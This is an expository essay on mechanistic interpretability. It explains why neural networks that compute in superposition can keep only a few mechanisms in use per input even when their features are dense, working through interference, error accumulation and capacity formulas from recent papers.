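# Why networks that compute in superposition should use few mechanisms per input, even when their features are dense

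## Features, mechanisms and what counts as being in use

A neural network computes in superposition when it carries out more separate computations than it has neurons. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what algorithms trained networks run. A network passes a list of numbers, its activations, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function, in the simplest case the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries of the resulting list are the layer's neurons. Theorists have written down weights that let computations share neurons, so that a network can carry out many more computations than it could if each needed its own neurons.

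Computations that share neurons interfere with one another. The known constructions keep this interference small by allowing only a few of the stored computations to be in use on any one input. Papers usually call this condition sparsity, but they also use the word for conditions on neurons and on the variables a network represents. One strand of the theory suggests that the condition applies to the computations, and that the variables they work on could be active on most inputs without harm. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "in use" means.

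### Features and superposition

A feature is a variable that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the grammatical gender of a word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weigh three working definitions of the term and commit themselves to none, but they are definite about the form that features usually take. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, a vector in the space of a layer's activations. The activation vector is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature: $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$

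A layer with 100 dimensions has room for 100 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Measuring the activations along one direction then also picks up a little of the others, and this unwanted signal is called interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them using a ReLU. When the features were dense, meaning non-zero on almost every input, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were zero most of the time, it represented more of them, along overlapping directions. Sparse features are seldom active together, and the ReLU can filter out the small amounts of interference that remain. So, at least in this toy model, features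 have to be sparse to be stored in superposition. However, the network only had to reproduce the features, without computing anything further from them.

### Mechanisms as parts of the weights

A mechanism is a part of the network's weights that carries out one computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for mechanisms by writing all of a network's weights as one long vector and splitting it into a sum of vectors, each a candidate mechanism. In their example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but they still form a single vector in parameter space. Removing that vector changes the output on an input that requires the fact, but should change nothing on other inputs. They describe such components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm", in contrast to representations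 of properties of the input.

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one component, the product $u v^\top$ of two vectors. Applied to activations $x$, it gives $u\,(v \cdot x)$. The number $v \cdot x$ measures how far the activations point along $v$, and the component passes on that multiple of $u$. In this sense it reads one direction and writes another. Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces,

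$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

and there are endlessly many ways to choose them. Singular value decomposition, the standard method from linear algebra, never needs more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, deliberately allow more, since a layer that computes in superposition may contain more mechanisms than that.

For example, in the network with five features and two dimensions, the first weight matrix has two rows and five columns, so its rank is at most two. Braun and colleagues nonetheless split it into five rank-one pieces, one per column. Each piece reads one input feature and writes that feature's direction in the two-dimensional space. If only the third feature is non-zero, the third piece does nearly everything the whole matrix does, and we could remove the other four.

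This example has exactly one mechanism for every feature, which helps explain why people often treat the two as the same thing. They don't have to match one to one in general. A mechanism may read a group of features together, and it may consist of several rank-one pieces in different layers, so counting rank-one components gives only a rough count of mechanisms.

### Three kinds of sparsity

A network can have few neurons firing, few features away from zero or few mechanisms in use, and it can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

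A network could have few mechanisms in use even while a large share of its neurons are active. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, about 20% of the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (the blocks that apply a simple nonlinearity such as the ReLU) are active at a time. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) cite this figure in *Circuits in Superposition 2* because their hand-designed network would have a much lower one, a difference they attribute to their particular design. That design suppresses noise by keeping most neurons below zero, where the ReLU is flat, but two neurons together can also form a flat stretch while both are active. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ equals 1 for every $x$ above 1, so small disturbances there have no effect.

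They do tentatively predict that each mechanism connects to only a small subset of the neurons. This wiring stays the same from one input to the next. In a similar vein, Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express activations in terms of many directions with few active at once. They are interested in tracing the circuits behind a model's behaviour, and a behaviour may depend on a handful of neurons even while a fifth of all neurons are firing.

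Features are sparse when each one is zero on most inputs, as in the experiment with five features. Mechanisms are sparse when each input uses only a few of the mechanisms in the network's weights. If one mechanism handles fifty features, an input can make all fifty non-zero and still use only that mechanism. Conversely, a single non-zero feature can bring fifty mechanisms into use if they all read it.

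The sparsity of mechanisms can be measured per input or per mechanism. Let $T$ be the number of mechanisms stored in the network and $z$ the number in use on one input. A mechanism's frequency is the share of all inputs on which it is in use. The average frequency over all mechanisms is $z/T$ (with $z$ averaged over inputs if it varies), but a limit on $z$ doesn't determine how often each mechanism is in use. For example, if $T$ is 1,000 and $z$ is 10, every mechanism might be in use on 1% of inputs. Alternatively, five mechanisms might be in use on every input, with the other five drawn from the remaining 995, each of which is in use on about 0.5% of inputs.

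*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into 9,972 live rank-one components. On average, 205 of them counted as in use at each position in a text, so the average component was in use at about 2.1% of positions. The training procedure has one penalty on how many components each input needs and another, steeper one on components that many inputs need. There would be no reason to separate these penalties if the number of components per input and the number of inputs per component always rose and fell together.

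### Three senses of "in use"

So far "in use" has gone without a definition, and the literature contains at least three.

Under one definition, a mechanism is in use when its input differs from a baseline at which it does nothing. For example, *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) counts a small network inside a larger one as in use when its input vector is non-zero. Under another definition, a mechanism is in use when its output is non-zero. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume something close to this when they require that all the neurons of an inactive circuit be zero.

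The remaining definition is causal and counts a mechanism as in use if removing it would change the output of the whole network. In Bushnaq and colleagues' stricter version, components are unused on an input only if any combination of them can be removed, wholly or partly, while the output stays approximately the same. Considering combinations matters when two components cancel each other. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it, so both count as in use.

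A small calculation shows how the definitions come apart. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons, and a component that reads the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and writes $u = (1, 0.5)$:

$$u v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer also adds a constant of $-1$ to each neuron before the ReLU. Suppose $v$ is the direction of the feature the component is meant to handle, and this feature has the value 2. The activations are then $(1.2, 1.6)$. The component reads 2 and writes $(2, 1)$, the constant reduces this to $(1, 0)$, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The component has received an input and produced an output. If later layers use the first neuron, removing the component also changes the result, so the component is in use on all three definitions.

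If that feature is instead zero and a different feature, with direction $(1, 0)$, has the value 1, the component still reads 0.6 because the two directions overlap. It writes $(0.6, 0.3)$. Adding the constant brings the neurons to $(-0.4, -0.7)$, and the ReLU sets both to zero. Without the component, the neurons would be at $(-1, -1)$ before the ReLU and still at zero after it. Removing only half of the component, or a tenth, would also leave both at zero. The component therefore has no effect on the neurons' outputs here, even though its input is non-zero.

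In a network with superposition, activations ordinarily interact with some components that are not causally important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure both how strongly the activations interact with each component of their language model and how causally important that component is, and they expect more components to interact than to be important. Similarly, when Bushnaq and Mendel count the small networks with non-zero inputs, they mean the inputs those networks are supposed to get. Because directions overlap, an idle network's weights still read a little of the other networks' signals.

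Whether a component produces an output does not determine whether it affects the result. If a later layer responds only when the first neuron exceeds 1.5, the output of 1 in the earlier case has no effect. Conversely, a component may write a large negative number to a neuron that something else would otherwise switch on. The neuron then outputs zero after the ReLU, but removing the component would let the neuron fire.

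The causal definition seems closest to the everyday meaning of "use", but under it, whether a component counts as in use depends on what else is happening in the layer. In the earlier example, a component reads 0.6 by accident. If another component adds 1 to the first neuron, that neuron will be at 0.6 when it should be at 0. Removing the accidental contribution would then change the activations and make them more accurate. Whether to call that contribution use or noise depends on how large a change in the output one is willing to ignore.

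### Where the claim comes from

The first constructions for computing in superposition implemented logic gates. An AND gate takes two features that are either on or off and produces a third. With mechanisms this small, having few features on is almost the same as having few gates in use.

Bushnaq and Mendel replaced the gates with small networks, each of which could perform any task. They sketched how to fit $T$ of them into one large network, provided that each forward pass (one run of the large network on one input) uses only $k$ of them, with $k$ much smaller than $T$. The number of small networks that fit then grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the large network, rather than the number of neurons, as it would if each small network had its own neurons. Part of the mathematics was wrong because errors built up too fast from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq fixed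 it with a somewhat different construction and kept the main conclusion.

Their repaired version uses $z$ in place of $k$. It has $T$ small networks, or circuits, each with $d$ neurons per layer. The large network has $D$ neurons per layer, where $D$ is greater than $d$ but less than $T \times d$. With $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 10$, for instance, 100 circuits can each have their own neurons, but if there are more circuits, some have to share. At most $z$ circuits may be in use on one forward pass. How large $z$ can be depends on how the interference adds up.

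The distinction between mechanisms and features comes from replacing gates with small networks. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that their argument does not require the small networks to work with one-dimensional variables along directions in activation space. Each small network occupies a subspace of the large network's activations. That subspace must be inactive on most inputs, but the representations inside it can take any form, including dense or nonlinear ones. They list this among several "very tentative" implications and add that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would lead a network to learn such circuits.

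Their claim is also narrower than the claim that features in general may be dense. They allow all of a circuit's variables to be active while the circuit is in use, but still assume that the variables return to zero when it is not. Braun and colleagues go further and write that parameter components may operate on inputs that are not sparse at all. If "in use" means receiving a non-baseline input, a mechanism that reads a feature that is almost never at its baseline is in use on almost every input, and a network with many such mechanisms cannot keep $z$ small. On the causal definition, the same mechanism could be idle on most inputs if something, such as a threshold, kept the feature from having any effect.

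## Why interference limits how many mechanisms can work at once

The case for using few mechanisms per input rests on a calculation of how noise spreads when circuits share neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq did this calculation for a network of their own design, in which they knew exactly which neurons served which circuit. Suppose that $T$ circuits of width $d$ share layers of width $D$, and that $z$ of the circuits are in use. The typical error in a working circuit, as a fraction of its signal, then comes out at about

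$$\sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}.$$

We would expect $z$ to appear in this expression, but $T$ is more surprising because it means that inactive circuits still add to the error.

### How the circuits share neurons

Each circuit is a small multilayer perceptron with $L$ layers. In layer $l$, circuit $t$ takes the $d$ numbers from its previous layer, multiplies them by its own $d \times d$ weight matrix and applies the ReLU:

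$$a_t^l = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_t^l\, a_t^{l-1}).$$

The large network does the same with $D$ numbers and a $D \times D$ matrix $W^l$. The circuits' weights are fixed, so Linsefors and Bushnaq can choose only $W^l$. They want a linear read-out of the large network's activations to recover every circuit's activations, up to a small error.

To do this, they copy each circuit neuron onto $S$ neurons of the large network. All $S$ copies should hold the same value, so their average stays close to that value even if another circuit has disturbed one of them.

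They then divide each layer into $d$ blocks of $D/d$ neurons. The first neuron of every circuit has its copies in the first block, the second neuron in the second block, and so on. This keeps neurons of the same circuit, which tend to be active together, from interfering with each other. Different circuits must share neurons within a block, but a rule based on prime factors spaces out the copies so that any two circuits share at most one neuron per block. The assignment also changes at random from layer to layer. Otherwise the same pairs of circuits would keep interfering with each other, and the errors would be much larger.

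For example, take $D = 10{,}000$ and $d = 10$, which gives ten blocks of 1,000 neurons. If every circuit had its own neurons, 1,000 circuits would fit. Suppose we want 20,000. A block of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs of neurons, and no two circuits may occupy the same pair. With $S = 7$, each circuit occupies 21 pairs, so 20,000 circuits occupy 420,000, which is possible in principle. With $S = 8$ they would need 560,000. Seven copies is therefore the most that this network could have, and each large neuron would then serve 140 circuits. (The prime-factor rule falls somewhat short of this ceiling.)

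The weight matrix follows from the layout. Let $E_t^l$ be the matrix of zeros and ones that copies the $d$ numbers of circuit $t$ onto its neurons in layer $l$, and let $U_t^l$ be the matrix that averages the copies again. Then

$$W^l = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t^l\, w_t^l\, U_t^{l-1}.$$

Read from right to left, each term averages the copies from the previous layer, applies the circuit's own weights and copies the result onto the next layer's neurons. Each circuit has one term, so each term is a mechanism. All $T$ terms stay in the sum for every input.

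The first layer is an exception. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that they can choose where to place the inputs, so they apply each circuit's first weight matrix before putting anything into the shared neurons. They admit that this might look like cheating, but a trained network could do the same. From the second layer onward, the network has to compute on values that are already in superposition.

### What the design takes for granted

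Linsefors and Bushnaq list four assumptions:

1. At most $z$ circuits are in use on any forward pass, and $z$ is much smaller than $D/d$.
2. Idle circuits ignore small disturbances. If noise slightly changes an idle circuit's activations in one layer, its activations in the next layer stay the same.
3. All the neurons of an idle circuit have the value zero.
4. The weights of different circuits in the same layer are uncorrelated, so that their errors add up at random and don't all push in one direction.

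The calculation assumes the limit on $z$ and shows how much relaxing it would increase the error or reduce the number of circuits.

The second assumption matters most, and not every circuit satisfies it. For example, a circuit that rotates a two-dimensional vector rotates small vectors as well as large ones, so it would pass noise on without shrinking it. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025), which describes a hand-coded test of the design, avoids this by adding an on/off variable to each circuit and rotating the vector only when the variable is on. Linsefors and Bushnaq say they can make any circuit robust in this way by adding two neurons to it, which raises $d$ by two.

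The third and fourth assumptions keep the construction simple. *Rotations in Superposition* drops the fourth but adds a missing requirement that a working circuit must not amplify the noise in its activations. The relative error must not grow from one layer to the next. Otherwise, with enough layers, even a tiny error would overwhelm the signal.

### Why the 2024 version failed

The earlier design in *Circuits in Superposition* instead gave each small network its own random subspace in a residual stream, a running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. Bushnaq and Mendel estimated the noise caused by overlap between these subspaces in one layer. They then argued by induction that if the error is small when it enters a layer, it is still small when it leaves.

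Linsefors checked the calculation and got the same noise for one layer, but found that the noise grew too much from layer to layer. The problem was the matrix that wrote the results back to the residual stream. This matrix was a sum of separate read-outs, one for each of the $T$ small networks, and adding up so many read-outs is very noisy.

In any design of this kind, an error that enters a layer is multiplied by the weights of all $T$ circuits. Unless something suppresses it, its mean square grows by a factor of about $Td/D$ in each layer. The circuits would need $Td$ neurons if they didn't share, so $Td/D$ is greater than 1 whenever there is any superposition. In the example with 20,000 circuits, $Td/D$ is 20, so the error itself grows by a factor of about 4.5 per layer. An error of 1% would reach 89% after three layers.

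### Signal spills into idle circuits

In the corrected design, the error arises in two stages. Suppose circuit $u$ is in use and puts the values $v$ on its neurons, while another circuit, $t$, reads its own neurons. If they share no neurons, $t$ reads none of $v$. If they share one neuron in each block, the shared neuron is one of the $S$ copies that $t$ averages, so $t$ reads $v/S$.

Each of the two circuits has $S$ neurons in a block of $D/d$, so the probability that they share one is about $S^2 d/D$. The mean square of what $t$ wrongly reads is this probability times the square of $v/S$:

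$$\frac{S^2 d}{D} \times \frac{|v|^2}{S^2} = \frac{d}{D}\,|v|^2.$$

The number of copies cancels out. Having more copies makes each collision milder, but it also makes collisions more frequent.

If the signals of the $z$ circuits in use are uncorrelated, their mean squares add up. An idle circuit then picks up an error with a mean square of about $zd/D$, relative to a working circuit's mean-square signal of 1. For a working circuit, the mean-square error is about $(z-1)d/D$, because a circuit doesn't interfere with itself. In the example, with five circuits in use, an idle circuit's error has a mean square of 0.005, so the typical error is about 0.07.

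*Rotations in Superposition* replaces $d/D$ with the slightly more precise $d/D - 1/(ST)$. The difference is zero when $ST = D/d$. We would expect this because all the copies of all the circuits then exactly fill the layer, so no circuit has to share and there should be no error.

Making the activations larger doesn't help. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that, for linear read-outs in general, multiplying all the activations by a constant increases the signal and the interference by the same factor.

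A circuit counts as "in use" here if it has non-zero activations, because its signal interferes with its neighbours. Even if its activity has no effect on the network's final output, it disturbs them in proportion to the square of its activations.

### Idle weights send it back

So far, the number of stored circuits $T$ hasn't mattered, because each idle circuit receives an error of about the same size however large $T$ is. If the network only had to store values and read them out once, there would be little else to consider.

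In the next layer, however, the large weight matrix still contains the weights of the idle circuits. Each idle circuit has a small false reading, and its weights multiply that reading and write the result onto its neurons in the next layer. Some of those neurons also belong to working circuits. By the same collision arithmetic, a working circuit picks up a share $d/D$ of the mean square of whatever another circuit writes. Nearly all of the $T$ circuits are idle, and each of them contributes, so the total is

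$$T \times \frac{d}{D} \times \frac{zd}{D} = \frac{zTd^2}{D^2},$$

provided the circuits' weights don't change the typical size of what passes through them. The typical error is the square root of this, which is the expression at the start of the section.

Only circuits in use produce a signal that can leak, so the size of the false readings depends on $z$. But idle circuits keep their weights, so the number of paths by which false readings can return depends on $T$.

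In the 2024 calculation, idle circuits add to the noise because their weights still act on the signals of active circuits. This puzzled a reader of *Circuits in Superposition*, who expected idle circuits to add only a small correction since they have almost no activations. The exchange that followed explained the noise by counting pairs. The input to a neuron is a sum over pairs of circuits, one whose weights reach that neuron and one that currently has a signal. Only the pairs that match a circuit's weights with its own signal are wanted. The rest are noise, and because they point in unrelated directions, the size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. With 20,000 circuits and five in use, there are 100,000 possible pairs across the whole network, and only five are wanted.

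This returning noise is larger than the direct spill between working circuits, by a factor of about $Td/D$ in mean square, or 20 in the example. It first appears in the second layer, because the inputs to the first layer are free of error. Small networks trained to study computation in superposition therefore don't have this noise if they have only one computing layer.

### Which noise gets through

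The calculation includes noise that passes from idle circuits to working ones. It leaves out noise that passes between idle circuits, because the flat part of the ReLU blocks it. If that noise got through, the mean-square error would grow by a factor of 20 per layer, which is what ruins a design without noise suppression.

If a neuron belongs only to idle circuits, the second and third assumptions together require its input to be below zero by some margin, so in practice each circuit needs a negative bias. A little noise leaves the input negative, so the ReLU removes the noise, just as it removed the accidental reading in the earlier example with two neurons. But when a working circuit gives a neuron a positive input, the ReLU passes the noise on in full. Such a neuron is open, meaning that small changes in its input reach the next layer.

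Noise can therefore only travel through open neurons. Each working circuit opens its $S$ copies in each of the $d$ blocks, so $z$ circuits open at most $zSd$ neurons. With $S = 7$ in the example, five circuits open up to 350 of the 10,000 neurons, or 3.5%. Fifty circuits open about 30%, allowing for shared neurons.

As long as few neurons are open, the error in idle circuits stays at about $zd/D$ in every layer. The error in working circuits accumulates because nothing corrects it. According to Linsefors and Bushnaq, its mean square in layer $l$ is about $(l-1)\,zTd^2/D^2$, which grows in proportion to depth. This is far slower than multiplying by 20 at each layer, but it still limits how deep the circuits can be unless they correct their own errors.

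The protection fails if the noise pushes an idle neuron above zero. That neuron then opens and lets in more noise, which can open further neurons. In the hand-coded test in *Rotations in Superposition*, this happened once the errors were large, and the errors then grew faster than the calculation predicts.

### How many circuits fit

The formula gives the following errors for the network with $D = 10{,}000$, $d = 10$ and $T = 20{,}000$, leaving out constant factors:

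| Circuits in use ($z$) | Error in an idle circuit | Error in a working circuit, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

An error of 1 means the noise is as large as the signal, so reading a circuit's output is no better than guessing the average. The same weights that work tolerably with five circuits in use are therefore useless with fifty, even though fifty is only 0.25% of the circuits in the network.

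The constants matter, so these figures are not a specification for a real network. In a comment on the hand-coded test, one of its builders wrote that the framework works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. In the example it is 0.02. To get below 0.004 with the same $D$ and $d$, we would have to store fewer than 4,000 circuits, which is still up to four times as many as fit without sharing.

Turning the error formula around gives a capacity. For the average error to be smaller than the signal, $zTd^2/D^2$ must be less than 1, so $T$ can be at most of order

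$$\frac{D^2}{zd^2}.$$

A network might need more than a small average error. If every circuit has to work on every permitted input, the designers must also deal with unlucky combinations, in which many small errors happen to push the same way. There are roughly $T^z$ ways to choose which $z$ circuits are in use. The largest of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times the typical one. Here $\log n$ is about $z \log T$, so in the worst case the mean-square error is larger by a factor of order $z \log T$. The capacity becomes

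$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2},$$

up to logarithms. The second factor of $z$ comes from the number of combinations. Linsefors and Bushnaq acknowledge that the draws aren't really independent, since each circuit keeps its place in the network from one input to the next, but they expect this to matter little when $z$ is much smaller than $T$.

With $z = 5$, the worst-case formula gives 40,000 circuits in the example, but including the logarithm it omits lowers this to below 5,000. So with 20,000 circuits and five in use, the typical error is tolerable, but some circuits will fail on some inputs. Direct spill can also be large in unlucky cases, since a circuit that shares neurons with all five working circuits could read a false value of $z/S = 5/7$. That is more than most idle circuits could be expected to filter out.

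Mere storage is much cheaper. Linsefors and Bushnaq compare their result with the number of $d$-dimensional features that a layer could hold if nothing had to compute with them, which is of order

$$\frac{1}{d}\,e^{D/(8zd)}.$$

In the example with $z = 5$ this is about 7 billion. The difference arises because stored features have no weights through which false readings could return. The mean square error in each read-out is about $zd/D$, however many features there are, and the total number $T$ matters only because more read-outs give more chances of an unusually large error. The limit therefore depends on the logarithm of $T$ rather than $T$, which makes the capacity exponential, but the number of features active at once still appears in the exponent. The underlying noise estimate comes from an earlier post, *Some costs of superposition*, which says that "superposition is not magic". A layer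 gains directions for its features but has to give up something else in return.

### When sharing stops paying

A network can always avoid interference by giving every circuit its own neurons. Then $D/d$ circuits fit, and all of them can be in use on every input. Sharing neurons only makes sense if it allows more than $D/d$ circuits.

On the average-error formula, sharing multiplies the number of circuits by

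$$\frac{D^2}{zd^2} \div \frac{D}{d} = \frac{D}{zd}.$$

This falls to 1 when $z$ reaches $D/d$. In the example, sharing breaks even at 1,000 circuits in use. With five in use, sharing could allow up to 200 times as many circuits as separate neurons would, and with fifty, up to 20 times as many.

Under the worst-case formula, the advantage is $D/(z^2 d)$, which disappears when $z$ reaches $\sqrt{D/d}$, or about 32 in the example. With fifty circuits in use, the formula allows only 400 shared circuits, so separate neurons would be better. Which break-even point applies depends on whether errors on an occasional combination of inputs are acceptable.

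The value $D/d$ is an extrapolation, because the derivation assumed that $z$ was much smaller. It still helps explain why sharing fails at that point. Even with one copy of each circuit neuron, $D/d$ working circuits would need as many neurons as the whole layer has, so almost every neuron would let noise through.

### From one design to every design

The construction shows that a network can hold many more circuits than it has separate room for, provided that few are in use at once. Another arrangement of weights might tolerate a larger $z$, so the construction doesn't prove that every network with this many circuits must use few of them at once.

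Bushnaq and Mendel expected all constructions to reach about the same limits in very wide networks, because specifying an operation takes some minimum amount of information, which the weights have to contain. They say in *Circuits in Superposition* that there is no superposition in parameter space, meaning that a network can have more features than its activations have dimensions, but can't carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters. If each circuit has $d^2$ weights per layer and the network has $D^2$, the number of circuits $T$ can be at most about $D^2/d^2$, at least if the circuits are unrelated.

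That bound holds for any design, but it doesn't contain $z$. The construction falls short of it by a factor of $z$ on average and $z^2$ in the worst case, and the information argument doesn't rule out a better design that reaches the bound.

When $z = 1$, a network can avoid interference entirely. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Alex Gibson, 2025) divides a layer into $D/d$ blocks of $d$ neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, $(i, j)$. The circuit's input starts in block $i$, along with a code for block $j$. The code puts a very large negative bias on every other block, so only block $j$ can be active in the next layer. The weights from block $i$ to block $j$ can then be exactly those of the circuit's first layer. The activity alternates between the two blocks until the circuit is finished. There are $D^2/d^2$ ordered pairs, so the network can hold that many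 circuits. The method needs two extra layers and slightly more than $D$ neurons per layer, because the codes also take up neurons. Gibson tested one layer of a similar network with 16,384 circuits of width 8, using 1,024 neurons for the blocks and another 256 for the codes.

In this network, circuits share neurons but each has its own patch of the weight matrix. This design doesn't directly extend to running two circuits at once. If one circuit goes from block 1 to block 2 while another goes from block 3 to block 4, both 2 and 4 have to be open. The weights from 1 to 4 and from 3 to 2, which belong to other circuits, then carry signals at full strength. Gibson prefers error-free designs because real networks can amplify small errors a great deal, which makes it hard to get concrete numbers from formulas like the ones above. The design shows that noise of the kind Linsefors and Bushnaq calculated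 can be avoided when one circuit is in use, but it doesn't show how much of that noise is unavoidable when ten are.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises two other constructions, which also differ in capacity. The one in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) alternates layers of logic gates with layers that correct errors, and can emulate circuits whose width is about the 3/2 power of the network's own. Adler and Shavit's construction applies a threshold after every stage and gets close to the square. Both remove noise during the computation, which suggests that some form of noise removal is hard to avoid, but two more examples don't prove it.

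#### A count of dimensions

A simple argument from linear algebra, which is separate from the calculation by Linsefors and Bushnaq, does give a limit on $z$ for every design of a certain kind. Suppose that $z$ circuits are in use and that each holds $d$ values, all of which can vary independently. Suppose also that a linear read-out has to recover all $zd$ values from the layer's $D$ activations. A linear map can't produce more independent outputs than it has inputs. Therefore

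$$zd \le D.$$

Allowing a small error doesn't much change this. If the values are uncorrelated and equally variable, the read-out can capture at most a fraction $D/(zd)$ of their total variance. With 2,000 circuits of width 10 in a layer of 10,000 neurons, it loses at least half of the variance, whatever the network's weights.

This is a necessary condition, and it limits $z$ to at most $D/d$, which is also the break-even point for average error. But the condition is weak. In the example it permits up to 1,000 circuits in use at once, whereas the construction with 20,000 circuits breaks down at about 50. Neither the number of dimensions nor the number of parameters rules out a network that holds 20,000 circuits and uses 500 of them at once.

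The condition also assumes that the values in different circuits are unrelated and that later layers decode the activations linearly. Related values take up fewer dimensions than their number suggests, and the argument about linear maps doesn't apply if the decoding is non-linear. Some limit remains even then, at least for one well-studied task. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) considers layers that hold $k$ active features and make the AND of any two of them available to a single threshold unit. It shows that $2k$ coordinates are enough, and that the number of coordinates must grow in proportion to $k$ even without a linear read-out. It also notes that a dimension count alone can't establish that a layer computes in superposition, because several different mechanisms could explain a layer with far fewer neurons than features.

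*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a stricter result for linear read-outs of features: the width must grow essentially as the square of the number of features active at once, whereas with non-linear decoding it only has to grow in proportion to that number. A rough calculation shows where the square could come from. Two random directions in $D$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{D}$. If $k$ active features all disturb a read-out in the same direction, the total error is $k/\sqrt{D}$, which is small only if $k$ is well below $\sqrt{D}$. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, that would mean well under 100 active features. This resembles the worst-case break-even point for circuits, and here too the disturbances partly cancel on a typical input. The limit also applies to features that a network only stores and reads, and does not account for the extra demands of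 computing with them.

#### Why Linsefors expects the result to generalise

Linsefors has a different reason for thinking that the construction isn't just one design among many. She expects each circuit to connect to only a small share of the neurons in basically any network that computes in superposition over several layers, because any connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. A working circuit's neurons have to let signal through to be useful, so the only way to keep noise down is to limit the number of open neurons. Avoiding this limit would take a completely different kind of noise reduction, which seems difficult with multilayer perceptrons alone. She and Bushnaq haven't investigated whether other operations in language models, such as layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations) or the softmax in attention, could provide it.

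The prediction is about how many neurons each circuit uses, but it also has a consequence for $z$. The noise depends on the total number of open neurons, which grows with the number of circuits in use, however few neurons each circuit has. So if Linsefors is right that noise control always works by keeping most neurons closed, then using few mechanisms per input is necessary as well as sufficient. "Closed" here means insensitive to small changes, and a group of neurons can be closed in this sense even while its members are active.

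She had some preliminary experimental support. In toy networks with a single computing layer, circuits connected to small sets of neurons only when she added noise to the inputs during training, to imitate what a later layer would receive. In a 2026 follow-up on loss functions, signed Linda and Phil, she confirms that noise made the network spread each circuit over far fewer neurons. She had expected a compromise, with enough neurons per circuit to distinguish the circuits, but the network used close to the minimum and showed no apparent tendency to maintain superposition.

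Linda and Phil attribute this to the training objective. The networks were trained to minimise mean squared error. For simple cases with one active feature, Linda and Phil calculate that this loss is the same whether features overlap in superposition, share a neuron completely or go unrepresented, so training doesn't favour keeping circuits distinct. The experiment therefore supports the claim that noise pushes circuits onto fewer neurons, but it can't show how that pressure would balance against the need to hold many circuits at once.

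## Features and neurons that are active on most inputs

A network that uses only five of its 20,000 circuits on an input can still have many nonzero activations, because the limit on $z$ applies to circuits, not activations. A circuit may have nonzero activations in all of its dimensions whenever it runs. Some variables, such as how far along a text the model is, may be present on nearly every input. Neurons that are on can also block noise as well as neurons that are off.

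### Density inside a circuit

*Circuits in Superposition* points out that a circuit can represent its variables in any form. It might, for example, store an angle $\theta$ as the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. When the circuit runs, both numbers are non-zero at every angle except four. If the circuit runs on only 0.025% of inputs (because five of 20,000 circuits run on each input), both numbers are zero on the other 99.975%.

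Dense activations don't add to the interference calculated in the previous section. The interference in another circuit has a mean square of $\frac{d}{D}|v|^2$, which depends only on the total squared length of the working circuit's activations $v$. Ten values of about 0.32 have the same squared length as a single value of 1, so they cause the same mean-square interference. Dense activations do open more neurons to noise, but the earlier count of 350 open neurons for five circuits already assumed that each circuit was using all ten of its dimensions.

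Density inside a circuit makes features harder to identify. A method that searches for rarely active directions might find the plane that represents the angle, but it can't use sparsity to choose a particular pair of axes within that plane. If we rotate the axes by 30 degrees, both new coordinates are still non-zero at almost every angle.

### What a dense feature costs

A variable that many circuits need on most inputs is harder to accommodate because it is almost always active. The following estimate of its effect on the network is rough and unpublished, but it uses the same kind of arithmetic as the error calculation for circuits.

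If a layer of $D$ dimensions has to hold $k$ dense features, the network can reserve one dimension for each and leave the remaining $D-k$ for everything else. The average-error capacity then falls from about $D^2/(zd^2)$ circuits to about $(D-k)^2/(zd^2)$. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, reserving 100 for dense features would reduce the number of circuits by about 2%, and reserving 5,000 would reduce it by three quarters. The limit from counting dimensions also tightens, from $zd \le D$ to $zd + k \le D$.

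Alternatively, the network can give the dense features random directions and let them overlap with everything else. Each overlap is about $1/\sqrt{D}$, so if the features vary independently, their contributions to any one read-out add up to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{D}}$$

per unit of the features' size. With 100 dense features in 10,000 dimensions, this is 0.1.

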